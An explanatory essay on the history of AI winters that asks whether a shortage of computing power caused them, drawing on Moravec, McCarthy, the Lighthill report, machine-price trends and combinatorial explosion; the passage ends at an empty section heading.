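# Why AI winters occurred while computer hardware kept improving exponentially

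## The two downturns and the hardware curve

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and reduced confidence in it. The phrase dates from 1984 and plays on "nuclear winter". Histories usually count two AI winters, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI winter* gives the usual dates, 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993.

Computers kept getting exponentially cheaper and faster during both downturns and the years between them. This is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of the winters, that early AI failed mainly because its computers were too slow and too small. According to History of Data Science's *AI Winter*, a typical popular retelling, the programs of the 1970s could handle only trivial versions of their problems, "mostly due to the lack of computing power at the time". If the field was short of computing power in 1974, it should have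 been in much better shape by 1987, but its funding collapsed again.

### Dates and events

Both pairs of dates are disputed. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), denies that there was a general winter in the 1970s. Historians agree on when the second downturn started but not on when it ended. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, says it was over by the mid-1990s, while other accounts extend it to 2000. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), calls it a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 AI was mentioned in a large collection of English texts less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak. The end dates probably differ partly because research budgets and public discussion of AI need not have recovered in the same year.

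The main events, in order:

- 1966: A committee under the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA issued a damning report on machine translation. American funding for that work dried up, as Haigh tells it in Communications of the ACM.
- 1969–1976: Congress restricted military money to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, Haigh to a law of 1973. DARPA, the US defence research agency and the largest funder of early AI, began to ask for more tangible results. It also ended a five-year programme on speech understanding without paying for the follow-on.
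- 1973: The applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote a hostile survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Most histories blame it for the collapse of British support.
- 1987: The market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were specialised workstations for Lisp, the main AI programming language, and general-purpose machines had overtaken them at far lower cost.
- 1993: Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme of ten years, came to its end. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put its extra spending on computer research at $1 billion and conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised.

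The 1987 entry seems at odds with the idea that a shortage of computing power caused the AI winters. Lisp machine makers lost their customers because ordinary computers had improved so much.

### What the hardware did

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years; Intel's *Press Kit* adds "with minimal rise in cost". Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, initially projected a faster rate. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that in 1965 he projected a doubling every 12 months for ten years, up to 65,000 components on a chip.

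The projection held, and *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributed the growth to three sources. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely, for a combined factor of 640. The number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold, so the remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit and device design, mainly from wasting less of the surface on wiring and isolation. Moore thought this third source could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade, which is still very fast growth. By the usual dates, that slowdown falls within the first AI winter, but it cannot have started the winter, because the number of components on a chip was still doubling about every year in 1974.

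Transistor counts measure useful computing only loosely. The usual measure of speed in this period is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is rough because an instruction may do more work on one machine than on another. Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, is speed divided by cost. The roboticist Hans Moravec collected figures for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he reports that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s.

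If something doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Ten years at a two-year doubling time hold five doublings, which is 32-fold growth. Twenty years hold ten, which is 1,024-fold. The 18-month rate compounds to a good deal more:

| Span | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (either winter, on the usual dates) | 8-fold | 16-fold |
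| 10 years | 32-fold | about 100-fold |
| 13 years (1974 to 1987) | about 90-fold | about 400-fold |
| 20 years | about 1,000-fold | about 10,000-fold |

A dollar bought roughly a hundred times as much computing at the start of the second winter as at the start of the first, and possibly more.

A computer's price-performance is different from its power, and much of the argument depends on the difference. Around 1970, the standard computer in AI laboratories was the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec gives its price when new as about half a million dollars. The largest scientific computers cost around $10 million and ran about 100 times as fast. They were only five times better per dollar, but a physicist with access to one had a hundred times the computing power of an AI researcher with a PDP-10,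 which the AI researcher was usually sharing. The hardware curve describes the computers on sale, but the computing power available to a research group also depended on its budget.

### Two forms of the compute-starvation account

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), written in the middle of the first downturn, gave the boldest version of the account. It estimated how far the PDP-10 fell short of a human nervous system, starting with vision. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges, so Moravec credited it with about a thousand operations per image. The eye handles ten images a second, each of about a million points, which makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced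 this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image. A second estimate, based on how many states neurons and computers can pass through in a second, put the whole nervous system about a million times ahead.

Moravec then went further, writing that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that the machines of the time made them impractical. This is the strong form of the account, in which researchers already had workable methods and lacked only fast enough machines. The weak form holds that computing power was necessary but that other things were missing too, such as better methods, data to learn from, or knowledge that nobody had yet written down. Moravec did not hold the strong form consistently. In the later version of the essay, he called slow machines "a major reason" for the difficulty, which is compatible with either form.

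The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) followed within weeks. They sit in a computer directory under the initials of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory. The *Comments* call the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubt that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing. They also say that existing computers might be enough if programmed well, which rejects even the weak form. But they grant that the shortest path may well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

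The best argument in the reply is arithmetic. A thousand simple operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. If the method for seeing were really known, a PDP-10 could therefore process one picture completely over a weekend, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. According to the reply, Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time. Nobody had such a demonstration. A slow computer can simply run longer when the task does not have to run live, so if speed were the only thing lacking, there should have been programs that gave the right answer far too late. Running longer does not make up for a lack of memory, however. Trial and error is also harder when each trial takes two days. Moravec would have raised this objection, because he thought more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and improve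 them as they went. The objection is fair, but it implies that the methods still needed improving.

Besides being argued in an essay, the strong form was used to justify funding. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, DARPA based its 1983 case for Strategic Computing on the assumption that existing approaches to language, vision and expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists) would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

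### What each form predicts about timing

If the strong form is right, tasks should be solved in order of the computing they need, each soon after an affordable machine is powerful enough. The program that finally succeeds should be recognisably the old one running on a new computer. A field that gets fast machines early should solve its problems early. Disappointment should also ease over time, since better hardware removes part of the only obstacle each year.

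The weak form predicts only that a task will not be solved before enough computing is available for it, and that success will come with a new method or a new source of data. The wait after the computing becomes available may be any length. The weak form does not predict when funders will lose patience, so its defenders need another explanation for the timing.

Steady hardware growth seems to refute the idea that too little computing caused the AI winters, because a cause that only moves in one direction cannot, on its own, produce an effect that falls, rises and falls again. Funding recovered in the early 1980s and fell again from the late 1980s, but the hardware curve has no dip during either downturn. If too little computing brought on the winter of 1974, a hundred times as much computing per dollar should have made another winter less likely in 1987.

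In 1976 Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall 100-fold in five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small machines of nearly PDP-10 power, so by 1986 it would buy the equivalent of a million, enough by his estimate to match a human being. The second winter began in 1987. The forecast failed partly because hardware improved more slowly than he expected. The doubling times he published in 1998 imply growth of about 64-fold over those ten years, not 1,000-fold. The missed date is therefore weaker evidence against the strong form than it would be if hardware had improved as he forecast.

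The account can also be consistent with smooth hardware growth in other ways. AI researchers may not have benefited from that growth. Moravec argues that the computers running AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets per machine fell as fast as prices did. Or a task may have a capability threshold, an amount of computing below which a method is useless and above which it works. If a task needs 1,000 MIPS and researchers have 1, they will wait twenty years at a two-year doubling time. Over a five-year programme, computing would grow about sixfold, and researchers would have nothing to show at the end despite the exponential improvement. Funders who had expected results could reasonably stop paying, and could do so more than once before hardware reached the threshold.

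In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially as the problem gets larger, which counts against the strong form. If a program has 30 options at each step, looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by 30, so a thousandfold gain from twenty years of hardware progress allows only about two extra steps. For a task of that kind, exponential hardware growth helps much less than it seems to, and waiting for faster machines is a poor substitute for finding a way to search less.

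### The questions to put to each case

We cannot decide between these possibilities from the hardware curve alone. Six episodes are documented well enough to help: the cuts of the 1970s, DARPA's speech programme, the expert-system and Lisp machine boom, the state programmes that paid for faster computers, computer chess, and neural networks. Four facts matter in each, and the first, how much computing the task needed, is the hardest to establish. The requirement depends on the method, and people usually learn it only after somebody has succeeded. Estimates based on the brain are imprecise. In 1976 Moravec equated a human nervous system with about a million PDP-10s, each of which he reckoned executed about a million instructions a second. By 1998 his figure for the brain was 100 million MIPS, a hundred times higher. If computing power doubles every two years, that revision adds about 13 years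 to the expected wait for a computer to match the brain.

The second fact is how much computing power the researchers had, which depended on the machine their program ran on and their share of it. If they had enough and still failed, the strong form is wrong for that task, regardless of how prices were changing.

The reasons funders gave for stopping also matter. A complaint that programs ran too slowly supports the compute-starvation account far better than one about upkeep, military relevance or broken promises. If funders didn't mention computing at all, that is weaker evidence against the account, because they may not have known about the problem. In the revised essay, Moravec claims that researchers had swept it "under the rug", partly because they feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them money. If he was right, some funders never heard the argument and could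 not have cited it.

The last is when somebody first did the task, and on what machine. If a method from the 1970s succeeded soon after affordable computers reached the required speed, that would favour the strong form. If success came many years later, or depended on a method nobody had at the time of the cuts, that would favour the weak form. If the machine was no faster than the ones researchers already had, a lack of computing power had not held the task up.

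## The computers AI programs actually ran on, 1960–1997

Moravec argues that budgets per machine fell as fast as computing prices, which kept AI programs near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. If he is right, those programs got almost no benefit from thirty years of hardware progress, and price-performance would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could do in this period.

According to Moravec, AI groups used progressively cheaper computers until about 1990. In the mid-1960s, when American defence agencies were spending freely in response to the first Soviet satellite, the groups could use supercomputers that cost $10 million. In the 1970s they had $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. Around 1990, 1 MIPS cost about $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper. After that, faster chips meant faster AI programs. Personal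 computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997.

### Do the two trends cancel?

Moravec's own doubling times, two years until 1980 and 18 months in the 1980s, provide a check. He gives a period for each price, so the single year in the table is a guess within that period.

| Year | Price of an AI machine | Growth in computing per dollar since the row above | Resulting change in the machine's power |
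|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $10 million | – | – |
| 1975 | $1 million | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1982 | $100,000 | 14-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1988 | $10,000 | 16-fold | 1.6-fold |

Over the 23 years, computing per dollar doubled nearly thirteen times while the price of a typical AI machine halved ten times, so the machine's power rose about sevenfold. This estimate is sensitive to the date of the last machine, the $10,000 workstation. The rise is threefold if the workstation belongs in 1986 and eighteenfold if it belongs in 1990.

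An independent estimate gives a similar result. *The Progress of Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2001), found that computer performance per constant dollar grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. Over 23 years, that rate gives about a 24,000-fold increase. Moravec's machine prices don't seem to be adjusted for inflation, and American consumer prices nearly quadrupled between 1965 and 1988, so the machines became nearly 4,000 times cheaper in constant dollars. Dividing the 24,000-fold increase by that fall in price gives a roughly sixfold rise in performance per machine.

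The fit is worse over the full thirty years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, says that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990. A later caption to his chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, puts the cost of an AI machine at millions of dollars in 1960 and a few thousand in 1990, a fall of roughly a thousandfold. Together, these figures imply that AI machines became about a hundred times faster. Some of that growth probably came around 1960, when Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, shows AI computers going from 0.1 to 1 MIPS. Some may have come at the close of the 1980s, when "widely available computers reached 10 MIPS", according to the same article that describes a freeze at 1 MIPS until 1990.

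The computers used for AI probably became several times faster between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, a tiny gain compared with the thousands-fold increase in the computing power a dollar could buy.

### The machines in the laboratories

The ratings of individual computers mostly support this. Moravec rates the PDP-10's original KA model at just under 1 MIPS and the later KL model, which Digital gave to Stanford's AI laboratory in the late 1970s, at 1.5. The KA figure may be too high, because the 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* put the KL at five times the speed of the KA. If the KL ran at 1.5 MIPS, the KA ran at about 0.3.

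Digital's next important machine for AI was the VAX-11/780. Compute! (1992) gives its base price as $130,000 in October 1977 and describes its speed as the standard for 1 MIPS. Many AI groups bought VAXes in the early 1980s, but each machine gave them no more computing power than Stanford had had with its KL. Moravec rates the Sun-3, a typical workstation of the mid-1980s, at about 1 MIPS and puts its price at about $10,000.

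Lisp machines are harder to place on this scale, because their designers built the hardware around the operations of one language and a MIPS rating misses most of that advantage. The advantage could be large, since Moravec estimated in 1976 that a job written in interpreted Lisp, which the computer translates as the program runs, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing as the same job in efficient machine code.

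These ratings measure computing per machine, which barely changed between 1976 and 1986, but computing per researcher may have grown tenfold. Researchers shared each PDP-10, and Moravec estimated that each user got about a tenth of its power, whereas a researcher with a Sun-3 had the whole machine.

Moravec's figures for the early 1990s look low, if anything. A National Academies volume quotes a rating of 20 VAX-equivalent MIPS for Intel's i486, a chip then selling for $950 in bulk. *Compute!* reported in 1992 that a desktop machine costing about $2,200, a sixtieth of the VAX's price, could deliver 41 times its performance. Moravec puts personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993. He may have meant the machines people were using rather than the newest ones on sale.

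Other fields were buying much faster computers than the ones AI programs ran on. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, says that AI programs of the early 1960s ran on the same class of supercomputer as weapons physicists' simulations, but that the weapons laboratories then upgraded repeatedly while AI "limped for a decade on old hardware". The largest scientific machines were already about 100 times as fast as a KA in the late 1970s. By 1990 they did a billion calculations a second, roughly a thousand times the speed Moravec estimates was available to an AI program.

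The gap between the computers that ran AI programs and the largest supercomputers kept growing even after the AI machines began to improve. In 1998 an AI program might run on a 500 MIPS computer, while the largest experimental supercomputers could reach a few million MIPS.

### How much computing does seeing take?

A plateau at 1 MIPS matters only if the tasks needed more. Moravec's yardstick was the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand what it does and programmers have written code that does something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the calculation:

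1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which brings the total to 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

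The first three steps are fairly solid because they compare a known function with programs that perform it. The fourth is much weaker because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that volume is the right thing to count. Moravec's article also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less than scaling by volume. The volume ratio is also rough. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, the largest that fits his description, would be about 1/30,000 of the brain's volume.

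In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained why his estimate kept rising. He first counted switching operations in the brain and got about a trillion operations a second, or 1 million MIPS. In the mid-1980s he began from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave ten times as much. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got another factor of ten. He called the extrapolation "risky".

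The retina figure is more useful than the brain figure for understanding the AI winters because it doesn't depend on estimates for the rest of the brain. A vision program on a 1 MIPS machine had a thousandth of the computing power needed to do the first stage of seeing as fast as an eye does.

### Did robot vision only need faster machines?

Moravec's own research is a good test of the strong form of the compute-starvation account. In the 1970s he was programming the Stanford Cart, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, to find its way around obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each image. By his account, he often had to process tens of images before he could tell whether a change had helped, which took hours. Many promising changes would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so testing them would have taken days or weeks. One was to take pictures more often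 than every two feet, which he was almost certain would help and which needed hardly any new code.

By 1980 the Cart could cross a 30-metre obstacle course in five hours. Even if it had a 1.5 MIPS computer to itself for that time, the trip took at most 27 billion instructions. A 1,000 MIPS computer of the year 2000 could execute them in under half a minute, which would move the Cart at about walking pace. This is the best evidence in Moravec's writings for the strong form, because the program worked, though imperfectly, and was far too slow.

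But the robots in Moravec's laboratory in 2000 used a different program from the Cart's. They divided the space around them into a grid and accumulated statistical evidence about whether each cell was empty or occupied. His group devised this method in the 1980s for flat maps. Three-dimensional maps seemed to require too much computation until 1992, when the group found ways to reduce it a hundredfold. If hardware performance doubles every two years, a hundredfold improvement takes more than 13 years. Faster machines and better methods both contributed. Moravec's group did not have the grid method in 1974, and in 1987 it still lacked the more efficient techniques that made three-dimensional grids practical.

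Moravec also lists what vision programs could do at each level of speed. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, at 100 MIPS a road, and at 1,000 MIPS they could build a rough three-dimensional picture of a room. Progress also depended on changes in the programs, which the list omits but Moravec describes elsewhere in the same article. The best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted for efficiency. At 100 MIPS they had too many adjustable settings for a programmer to tune, and learning from examples worked better. Programs for reading printed text changed similarly, from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to systems that learned unusual typefaces. More computing made learning practical, but people still had to collect the examples and work out how programs could learn from them.

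Moravec expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, partly because programs had already done it at 10 MIPS in about an hour. The strong form predicts slow demonstrations like this one, and it seems to hold for some vision tasks.

Automated proof offers a cleaner comparison. In 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. A 1 MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years, longer than any laboratory would have tolerated. One of the largest scientific machines of the late 1970s, about 100 times as fast as a KA, might have finished in a few weeks if it had enough memory. A rich laboratory could therefore probably have obtained the hardware for this proof two decades earlier, but it would not have had the program.

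### Which came first, the slow machines or the cuts?

If budgets determined how much computing AI had, the downturn partly caused the shortage. Moravec's history of the 1970s supports this. Support for AI fell, the main laboratories used ageing PDP-10s for almost the whole decade, and Stanford got its faster model only as a gift. Slow machines may then have made later results worse, which would have made money harder to find. But the first cuts came before this cycle could have started, so something else must explain them.

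The plateau also lasted through periods when funding was not falling. Funding improved in the early 1980s, yet by Moravec's figures the price of a typical AI machine dropped tenfold. He says this happened because more research groups were sharing the money and researchers liked having their own computer instead of waiting their turn on a shared one. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines ought to have been powerful enough. The field preferred Sun-3s to supercomputers, and a thousand Sun-3s cost as much as one $10 million supercomputer.

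That preference was debatable. In the commentaries that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published with Moravec's article, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer any AI researcher could get. If it was the median, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everybody else. A plateau in the typical machine would not have mattered much if a handful of groups had been able to try their best ideas on a big one. Computer chess was the main public case where researchers had that chance. Moravec thinks that those working on oil exploration and intelligence gathering had it too, but little of their work was published.

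Neither a plateau nor steady growth in computing power can explain why AI funding fell, recovered and fell again. AI programs had about 1 MIPS in the confident 1960s, the lean 1970s, the boom of the early 1980s and the start of the second winter. Moravec's account gives a reason not to expect that a hundredfold improvement in price-performance would have protected AI in 1987, since researchers had not received most of it. Why funders were patient in some years and not in others still needs a separate explanation.

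By Moravec's dates, the power of the computers AI programs ran on began to climb in 1990 and had grown about tenfold by 1993. All of that growth falls within the usual dates for the second winter, so the end of the plateau doesn't match the funding either.

### McCarthy's opposite view

Moravec wrote his 1976 essay as a student of John McCarthy, and it directly contradicted what McCarthy believed. Besides estimating computing power, Moravec argued that intelligence could not be as hard to build as people assumed, because octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved it separately. He thought AI researchers were wasting years looking for economical methods that might not exist, and he compared their work with early aviation. An inventor with a weak engine has to design an almost perfect wing, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the shape once they have something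 in the air.

He also accused leading figures of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics and to find general laws before building anything. He proposed instead to connect up to a million cheap processors, each able to send messages to any other, and start experimenting. He later put the cost at a few billion dollars over ten years, an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, but no such programme followed.

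The comparison with flight holds only if extra computing improves a program as thrust helps a shingle fly, which is the point in dispute. The effect of thrust was well understood. Extra computing helps a program only if the program has some way to turn it into better answers, and for many tasks in 1976 nobody knew one.

McCarthy held the opposite view for at least thirty years. Moravec recalls him joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier (about 1977, the time of the PDP-10 and the first VAX) were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person at a task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently.

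McCarthy's claim that a good enough program for a 1977 computer could exist is very hard to test, because he would have taken any success that used a lot of computing as evidence only that its designers lacked understanding. His example was Go, where programs in 2007 were still very weak. He called this a scandal and thought the way to fix it was to learn how people break a position into parts. DeepMind's AlphaGo program later succeeded at Go, and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) places it at the start of a new class of systems that used 10 to 100 times as much computing as systems on the previous trend. McCarthy's view was therefore a poor guide to how the problem would be solved, although he could have replied that a better program would have needed far less computing.

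Replying to McCarthy in *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allows that the hardware of the day might seem sufficient for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. He thought this explained why people in the same laboratories disagreed. Programs that drew inferences or played games performed at a modest human level in the 1970s on about 1 MIPS, so the people writing them saw no shortage. People working on vision found that a single image filled the memory and that serious analysis took hours. Moravec argues that early computers looked powerful at arithmetic and formal reasoning because people are bad at both, and feeble at vision because people are extremely good at seeing.

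This division is sensible, and it makes a shortage of computing a strong explanation for slow progress in vision, robotics and perhaps speech, but a much weaker one for programs that reasoned with rules.

### Computing per AI system before and after 2010

Later researchers have instead measured the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning system. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and found that this total doubled about every 21 months before 2010, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 29 months. An earlier OpenAI analysis, which they cite, found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. Both rates are close to Moore's law.

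Doubling every 21 months from 1960 to 1990 multiplies the total number of operations by more than 100,000. This is compatible with Moravec's plateau in computer speed, because the total depends on how long a program runs as well as on how fast the computer is. The trend of Sevilla and colleagues starts at about 30,000 operations in 1952 and reaches roughly 700,000 in 1960, which is less than a second of work for a 1 MIPS machine if each operation takes one instruction. By 1990 it reaches about 80 billion, or roughly a day on the same machine. Longer runs alone could therefore have produced the whole increase. The data are also thin, with only 19 systems from before 2010, chosen largely for their fame. They exclude programs that did not learn, which made up much of the AI that funders were paying for.

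Sevilla and colleagues find that the trend changed sharply after 2010, with training compute doubling roughly every six months. They link this to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to higher spending and less to better hardware. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* similarly credits researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. If price-performance doubles every two years, hardware accounts for growth of only about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets and longer training runs must account for the remaining factor of three.

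Before 1990, shrinking budgets per machine cancelled most of the improvement in hardware, which produced Moravec's plateau. After 2010, growing budgets multiplied the improvement instead. In 1998 Moravec doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human being. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played Go.

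## The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, was pressing for a PDP-10, the computer most American AI researchers used. He needed the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, to pay for it. The council was also receiving more and more applications for all kinds of AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an opinion from outside the field, so he asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics famous for his work on fluid flow.

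Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with comments by four other scientists. He presented it as a personal view formed in two months of reading, conversation and letters. The historian Jon Agar writes in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill charged the council for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

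### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print, translate or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He called category B both "building robots" and a "bridge" between the other two. It covered programs and machines that imitated human abilities, such as seeing, handling objects, using language and solving puzzles, without doing a useful job or explaining how the brain works.

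Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped. He thought robot-building, which was meant to link the two, had failed, and without that link he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. Over the next 25 years, he expected automation to move closer to engineering, and brain modelling to psychology and neurobiology. He expected robot-building to lose prestige and then funding.

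The published version has no costed recommendations and omits everything Lighthill wrote about particular British projects, so it does not specify which grants the council should stop. But anyone who accepted his analysis had a reason to turn down category B work, which included most of what AI researchers considered their field.

Lighthill's evidence was a list of disappointments. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with little useful result. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and chess programs played only as well as good club amateurs. Programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lighthill admired it, but he considered its need for so much human knowledge a serious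 setback for anyone hoping to build general intelligence.

Lighthill knew that computing power was scarce, but he did not think that more of it would make general-purpose AI succeed. In his survey, he gave limited computer power as one reason robots worked only in miniature worlds of coloured blocks, and he found the amount of computer time needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging". Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which held typed conversations about blocks on a table, impressed him, but he noted that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse slowly about a tiny subject. He also mentioned scientists who wanted to deny computer capacity to theorists until experimental psychologists and neurophysiologists had all they needed.

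### Combinatorial explosion

His reason was the combinatorial explosion, which he singled out as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Suppose a program solves a problem by trying sequences of steps and has *b* choices at each step. Looking one step ahead means examining *b* cases, two steps ahead *b* × *b*, and *d* steps ahead *b*^*d*. The table assumes ten choices at each step and a program that examines 1,000 cases a second, which is plausible for a 1 MIPS machine that spends 1,000 instructions on each case.

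| Steps ahead | Cases to examine | Time at 1,000 cases a second | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 12 days |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32,000 years | 32 years |

The faster machine gets three steps further in the same time. In general, a machine *k* times faster adds log *k* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of choices per step, however deep the search already was. If computers double in speed every two years, a program with ten choices per step gains one step about every six and a half years, so its search depth grows only linearly while the hardware improves exponentially.

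Lighthill wrote that the researchers most involved in writing programs to prove mathematical theorems had seen the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

Reducing the number of choices a program has to try helps far more than a faster machine. A program with ten choices at each step can search nine steps ahead by checking a billion cases. If it can safely ignore seven of the ten, it can search almost 19 steps ahead with the same number of cases. Reaching that depth with hardware alone would require a machine nearly ten billion times faster, or about 66 years of speed doubling every two years. AI researchers used the word "heuristic" for a rule of thumb that narrows a search like this.

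The argument greatly weakens the strong form of the compute-starvation account, which says that researchers already had workable methods and lacked only speed. Researchers already knew that exhaustive search would solve a great many problems on a fast enough machine, but for most of those problems no such machine was coming. With ten choices at each step, a laboratory that relied on exhaustive search and doubled its computing power every two years would have gained less than one extra step of search depth over a five-year grant.

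But the explosion affects only tasks where the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding edges in an image takes work proportional to the number of points, so a machine 1,000 times faster can handle 1,000 times as many points. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, the same machine can handle a problem ten times as large. If the work doubles with each item added, it can handle only ten more items. Moravec estimated that the first stage of seeing takes 1,000 MIPS, a fixed requirement that twenty or thirty years of hardware progress could meet.

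Lighthill did not distinguish between these cases. He was discouraged by how slowly programs recognized everyday objects, but faster machines would ease at least part of that problem. He also blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failure of programs to learn more than a handful of spoken words. The number of possible sentences does explode as sentences get longer, but the work of comparing one spoken word with a list of stored words grows only in proportion to the list. His argument was much stronger for theorem proving and general problem solving. Even there, the value of searching a few steps further depends on the task, and in chess it can be large.

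### What NP-completeness added

Lighthill argued from the experience of programmers, so somebody might still find a general method that avoided the combinatorial explosion. A theory that Stephen Cook and Richard Karp developed in 1971 and 1972 gave a reason to doubt this. It concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as fitting a set of lectures into rooms without clashes. Some of these problems, called NP-complete, are so general that an efficient method for any one would yield an efficient method for all the rest. A method is efficient in this sense if its work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. Nobody in the 1970s knew an efficient method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believed that none existed.

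When AI researchers applied this theory to their own problems, the key tasks in problem solving, game playing, planning, learning and reasoning seemed to be NP-complete or worse, according to the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. A general planning program that was always fast would therefore also have provided a fast way to solve hundreds of unrelated problems in scheduling, routing and design, which nobody had found. The combinatorial explosion thus looked like a property of the tasks themselves, which neither a faster computer nor a better general-purpose program could be expected to remove.

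However, the theory is about worst cases, and a program may still solve most of the examples people care about or find an answer that is good enough. Haigh describes the progress that followed as slow and painful, with methods that worked in some cases and not in others. Faster machines help such methods by extending the range of cases a program can finish. So the theory rules out waiting for hardware as a general strategy, but it is compatible with the weak form of the account, in which computing power is one of several things a task needs.

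### The replies

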